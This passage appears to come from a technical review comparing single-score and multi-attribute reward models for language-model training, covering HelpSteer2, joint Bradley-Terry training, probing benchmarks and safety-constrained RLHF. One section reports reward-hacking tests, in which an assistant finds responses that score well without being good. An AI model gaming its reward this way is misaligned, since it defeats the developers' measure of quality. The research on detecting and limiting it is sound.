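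These results don't rule out a benefit from other attributes. In HelpSteer2, correctness ratings nearly duplicate helpfulness ratings. Raters also agreed much less about coherence and complexity (0.43) than about helpfulness (0.79), on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The dataset has no ratings for harmlessness, the attribute most likely to conflict with helpfulness.

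The quality of the labels mattered far more than the number of outputs. Wang and colleagues trained an earlier 70-billion-parameter model separately on two datasets that rate the same five attributes. It scored 66.1% with the original HelpSteer ratings and 88.8% with HelpSteer2.

### Learning from choices and ratings together

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, makes the strongest recent case for several outputs. The researchers train one network to produce both a single Bradley-Terry score and a set of attribute predictions. The training loss is the sum of the usual penalty on pairs of responses and the squared error on ratings, so both kinds of label shape the same internal representation. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets.

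The table below gives RewardBench accuracy when responses are scored using only the Bradley-Terry output. The middle column shows a rival method that uses no attribute ratings and also trains the network to write text, to keep it from relying too heavily on quirks of the preference data.

| Network and number of pairs | Choices only | Choices and text writing | Choices and attribute ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
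| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

Joint training raised accuracy by 3.5 to 9.3 points, and the text-writing method achieved 72% to 91% of that gain without any attribute ratings. Most of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the network general. However, the figures in the first two columns come from an earlier paper, which weakens the comparison. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the text-writing method themselves, its results varied widely with the settings and were worse than those from training on choices only.

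Joint training improved the attribute outputs even more. The average of their predictions was 4.4 to 13.9 points more accurate on RewardBench than after training on ratings alone. High-quality attribute ratings are scarce, so it helps to train the network on choices too, which are plentiful. With a gate like ArmoRM's, a jointly trained 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM's accuracy of 90.4% using about one-sixteenth as much data.

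### Does the gain carry over to new data?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested reward models on comparisons unlike those in their training data. These are the results for Gemma 2B with 400,000 training pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings:

| Test | Choices only | Choices and text writing | Choices and attribute ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training collection | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
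| HHH Alignment | 73.4% | 79.6% | 83.2% |
| MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.4% |

The top row comes closest to measuring how well the models predict new choices, and joint training adds 3.9 points there. The largest gain is on HHH Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. HelpSteer2 has no harmlessness ratings, so the gain can't come from having a separate output for each of the three. On MT-Bench, joint training tied with the text-writing method, and an ensemble of three ordinary reward models scored slightly higher than both, at 73.7%. With 40,000 pairs, joint training scored highest on all three tests.

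A second group of tests examined reward hacking, in which an assistant finds responses that score well without being good. In one test, a language model wrote up to 405 responses to a prompt and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. In another, the reward model guided ordinary reinforcement learning. The prompts came from a collection the reward models had not trained on. A separate "gold" reward model then scored the results.

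With Gemma 2B, the gold score kept rising for the jointly trained model in both tests. For the text-writing method, the score rose during reinforcement learning but fell as the number of responses to choose from grew. With the larger Mistral 7B, neither ordinary training nor the text-writing method showed clear reward hacking, although joint training still did better.

However, the gold judge is itself a reward model with one output. The tests show that attribute ratings can help a developer pursue a single score more safely, but any preference that this score omits would count as an error. GPT-4o, which is also a stand-in for people, preferred assistants trained with the joint model to those trained with the choices-only model 71% to 76% of the time.

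### A gain can come from one dimension

Suppose approval has only one dimension, quality, and each attribute rating is a noisy measurement of it. A model that learns from five ratings will still predict people better than a model that learns from one, because averaging the ratings partly cancels out the noise. If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, one rating correlates with quality at 0.71, and the average of five correlates with it at 0.91.

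The theory behind joint training relies on much the same effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, extra outputs reduce the error of the main one because each adds information about the shared network. They assume that the attributes are, on the whole, positively correlated with overall preference, which would be fully satisfied if every attribute measured the same quality.

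Even repeating the same information in another form can help. In one experiment, researchers turned HelpSteer2's ratings into choices between responses by adding up each response's attribute scores, then trained on the ratings and choices together. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 51.3% to 56.8% without any new judgments. UltraFeedback gave a similar gain, from 50.0% to 56.3%. All four figures are close to what guessing would give, so the results are weak in absolute terms.

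Attribute ratings can also correct a mistake in a single score. If longer responses usually win, a model trained only on choices may learn to reward length itself. Training it to predict verbosity separately encourages it to distinguish length from quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that training an assistant with the choices-only model raised only its complexity and verbosity scores, while its helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores fell. With the joint model, all five rose. But the joint model also produced these scores, which favours the assistant trained with it.

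ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, against 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its network, but this gain has several possible causes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only the attribute outputs and the gate, so the original model must have contained useful information that its score didn't reflect. But they trained the new parts on about 585,000 rated examples and a million pairs, which may also explain some of the gain. A fair control would train a single output on the same pairs. Another would replace the 19 attributes with 19 random directions, since random directions accounted for much of the gain from Decomposed Reward Models.

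### A tie doesn't prove one dimension either

Reward models with one output and with five scored almost the same in HelpSteer2-Preference, but this result is equally inconclusive because the test has one right answer per item. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A because they value directness, and 40% prefer B because they value caution. A test that records the majority choice marks A as correct, and both a model with one score and a model that predicts each group's preference would pick A. Only a test that used each person's own choices could distinguish the two models.

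Many RewardBench items test correctness or safety rather than taste. The reasoning section compares correct with incorrect answers to maths and coding problems, and the safety section compares refusals with compliance. People may agree about most of these pairs even if their approval has several dimensions.

Wang and colleagues also removed much of the disagreement from their training data, HelpSteer2-Preference. For each pair, they kept the three most similar judgments and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three judgments were far apart, and another 22% where the rounded average showed no preference. On the same scale as before, agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This filtering makes sense if disagreement is mostly carelessness, but it also removes the pairs on which people would disagree because they weigh qualities differently.

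### Do single-output models already encode the attributes?

A reward model with one output can still distinguish several attributes internally. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze existing reward models and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each attribute from the embedding that the model turns into a score. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers six attributes, with harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF and ratings of the other five from HelpSteer. The easy version has two labels per attribute, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

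These are the easy-version results for FsfairX, an ordinary reward model with one output, and for the baseline built on the same language model, Llama 3 8B:

| Attribute | Baseline | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 77.1% | 83.2% |
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Correctness | 61.8% | 69.8% |
| Coherence | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| Complexity | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Verbosity | 78.3% | 79.5% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their representations but struggle to capture every dimension well. It is hard to tell how much the models learned from preference data, because they say the baselines had trained on such data but also contrast them with models trained on it at scale. If the baselines had little or no such training, most of the information was already in the language model before preference training.

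Some of the accuracies may reflect guessing. On complexity, nine of the eleven reward models in the main results scored between 90.7% and 91.1%, and five scored exactly 90.9%. That would happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the probes nearly always predicted it. On harmlessness, RM-Gemma-2B scored 54.5% on the easy version and 45.5% on the hard one. The two add up to exactly 100%, as they would if its probe always predicted "harmful" in one version and "harmless" in the other. FsfairX's 83.2% on harmlessness is therefore much better evidence than its 90.8% on complexity.

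A probe also can't show whether the reward model uses an attribute, because the score may give no weight to something the network represents clearly. Huo and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on each attribute correlated at more than 0.8 with how well an assistant trained on it performed on that attribute. But their ten reward models differed only in the underlying language model and the amount of training data. More data probably improves every attribute at once, which would produce these correlations even if the attributes had no separate effects.

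Attribute information can be useful without changing the score. Huo and colleagues kept the reward as a single number during reinforcement learning, but discarded responses whose internal representation was far from all the typical examples of the six attributes, because the reward was less likely to be reliable for those responses. The trained assistant's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54.3%.

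### Can one score reproduce every attribute's ranking?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, offer a more general argument against single scores. When there are several attributes, they say, there is in general no score r such that, for any two responses i and j:

r_i > r_j if and only if r_i^(k) > r_j^(k) for every attribute k

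where r_i^(k) is response i's score on attribute k. This is correct when attributes conflict. In the opening example, response A rates 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and B rates 2 and 3. No single score can rank A above B to match helpfulness and B above A to match harmlessness.

But a score for overall approval doesn't have to reproduce either ranking. The person in that example has totals of 2.2 for A and 2.4 for B, and those totals perfectly predict their overall choices. The argument shows that one score can't account for all the separate attribute judgments, but one score might still explain the overall choice.

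The formula would matter more if people preferred a response only when it was better on every attribute and were otherwise indifferent. Suppose that, on two attributes, X rates 2 and 2, Y rates 1 and 1, and Z rates 0 and 3. Someone who chose this way would prefer X to Y but be indifferent between X and Z and between Z and Y. No single score can represent these preferences, because X would have to equal Z and Z would have to equal Y, yet X would have to be higher than Y. This pattern would be evidence against one score per person, but only if researchers observed it in people's overall choices.

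Sun and colleagues' method can also be reduced to a single score per response. It turns each attribute's ratings into a set of target probabilities for the responses, then averages the sets using chosen weights. If helpfulness gives A 70% and B 30%, harmlessness gives A 20% and B 80%, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, each response gets 50%. Giving A and B equal scores would produce the same probabilities. With more responses, the logarithm of each response's averaged probability serves as its score.

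Sun and colleagues vary the weights during training so that users can change the trade-off later. But in their formula, the language model doesn't receive the weights as an input, and the penalty is linear in the target probabilities, so training on many random weightings is equivalent to training on their average. The model could learn separate trade-offs only if its input indicated which weights applied.

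### What a single score loses

Separate ratings can't be recovered from their total. If a developer stores only the totals, 2.2 for A and 2.4 for B, nobody can work out which response a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would prefer. With the separate ratings, the answer is A, by 2.6 to 2.2. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the separate ratings in HelpSteer2 to define many targets, each with a different mixture of the five attributes, and tests how well a model can adjust to each.

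A single score also can't enforce a safety limit that the developer sets afterwards. Suppose three responses to a dangerous request have these rewards and costs, where a cost above 0 means unsafe:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Reward − 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Warning with a safe alternative | 3 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | −2 | 2.0 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the warning scores highest. If a more capable model writes instructions with a reward of 9 and the same cost, their total rises to 7, well above the warning's. The developer could restore the warning's lead by raising the penalty above 1.2, but above 2 the bare refusal would score highest. A rule that excludes every response with a positive cost needs no such adjustment, but it requires a separate estimate of the cost.

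Safe RLHF makes this adjustment automatically, but it limits only the average cost. If one response in a hundred has a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0. The method also doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tries to provide that guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

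Once an assistant has trained on r − λ × (c − d), its behaviour reflects the values of λ used in training. Changing the trade-off afterwards normally means training it again, even if the reward and the cost are separate outputs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method that leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes each response. A developer can then change the trade-off without retraining the language model, provided that the reward and the cost are still separate.
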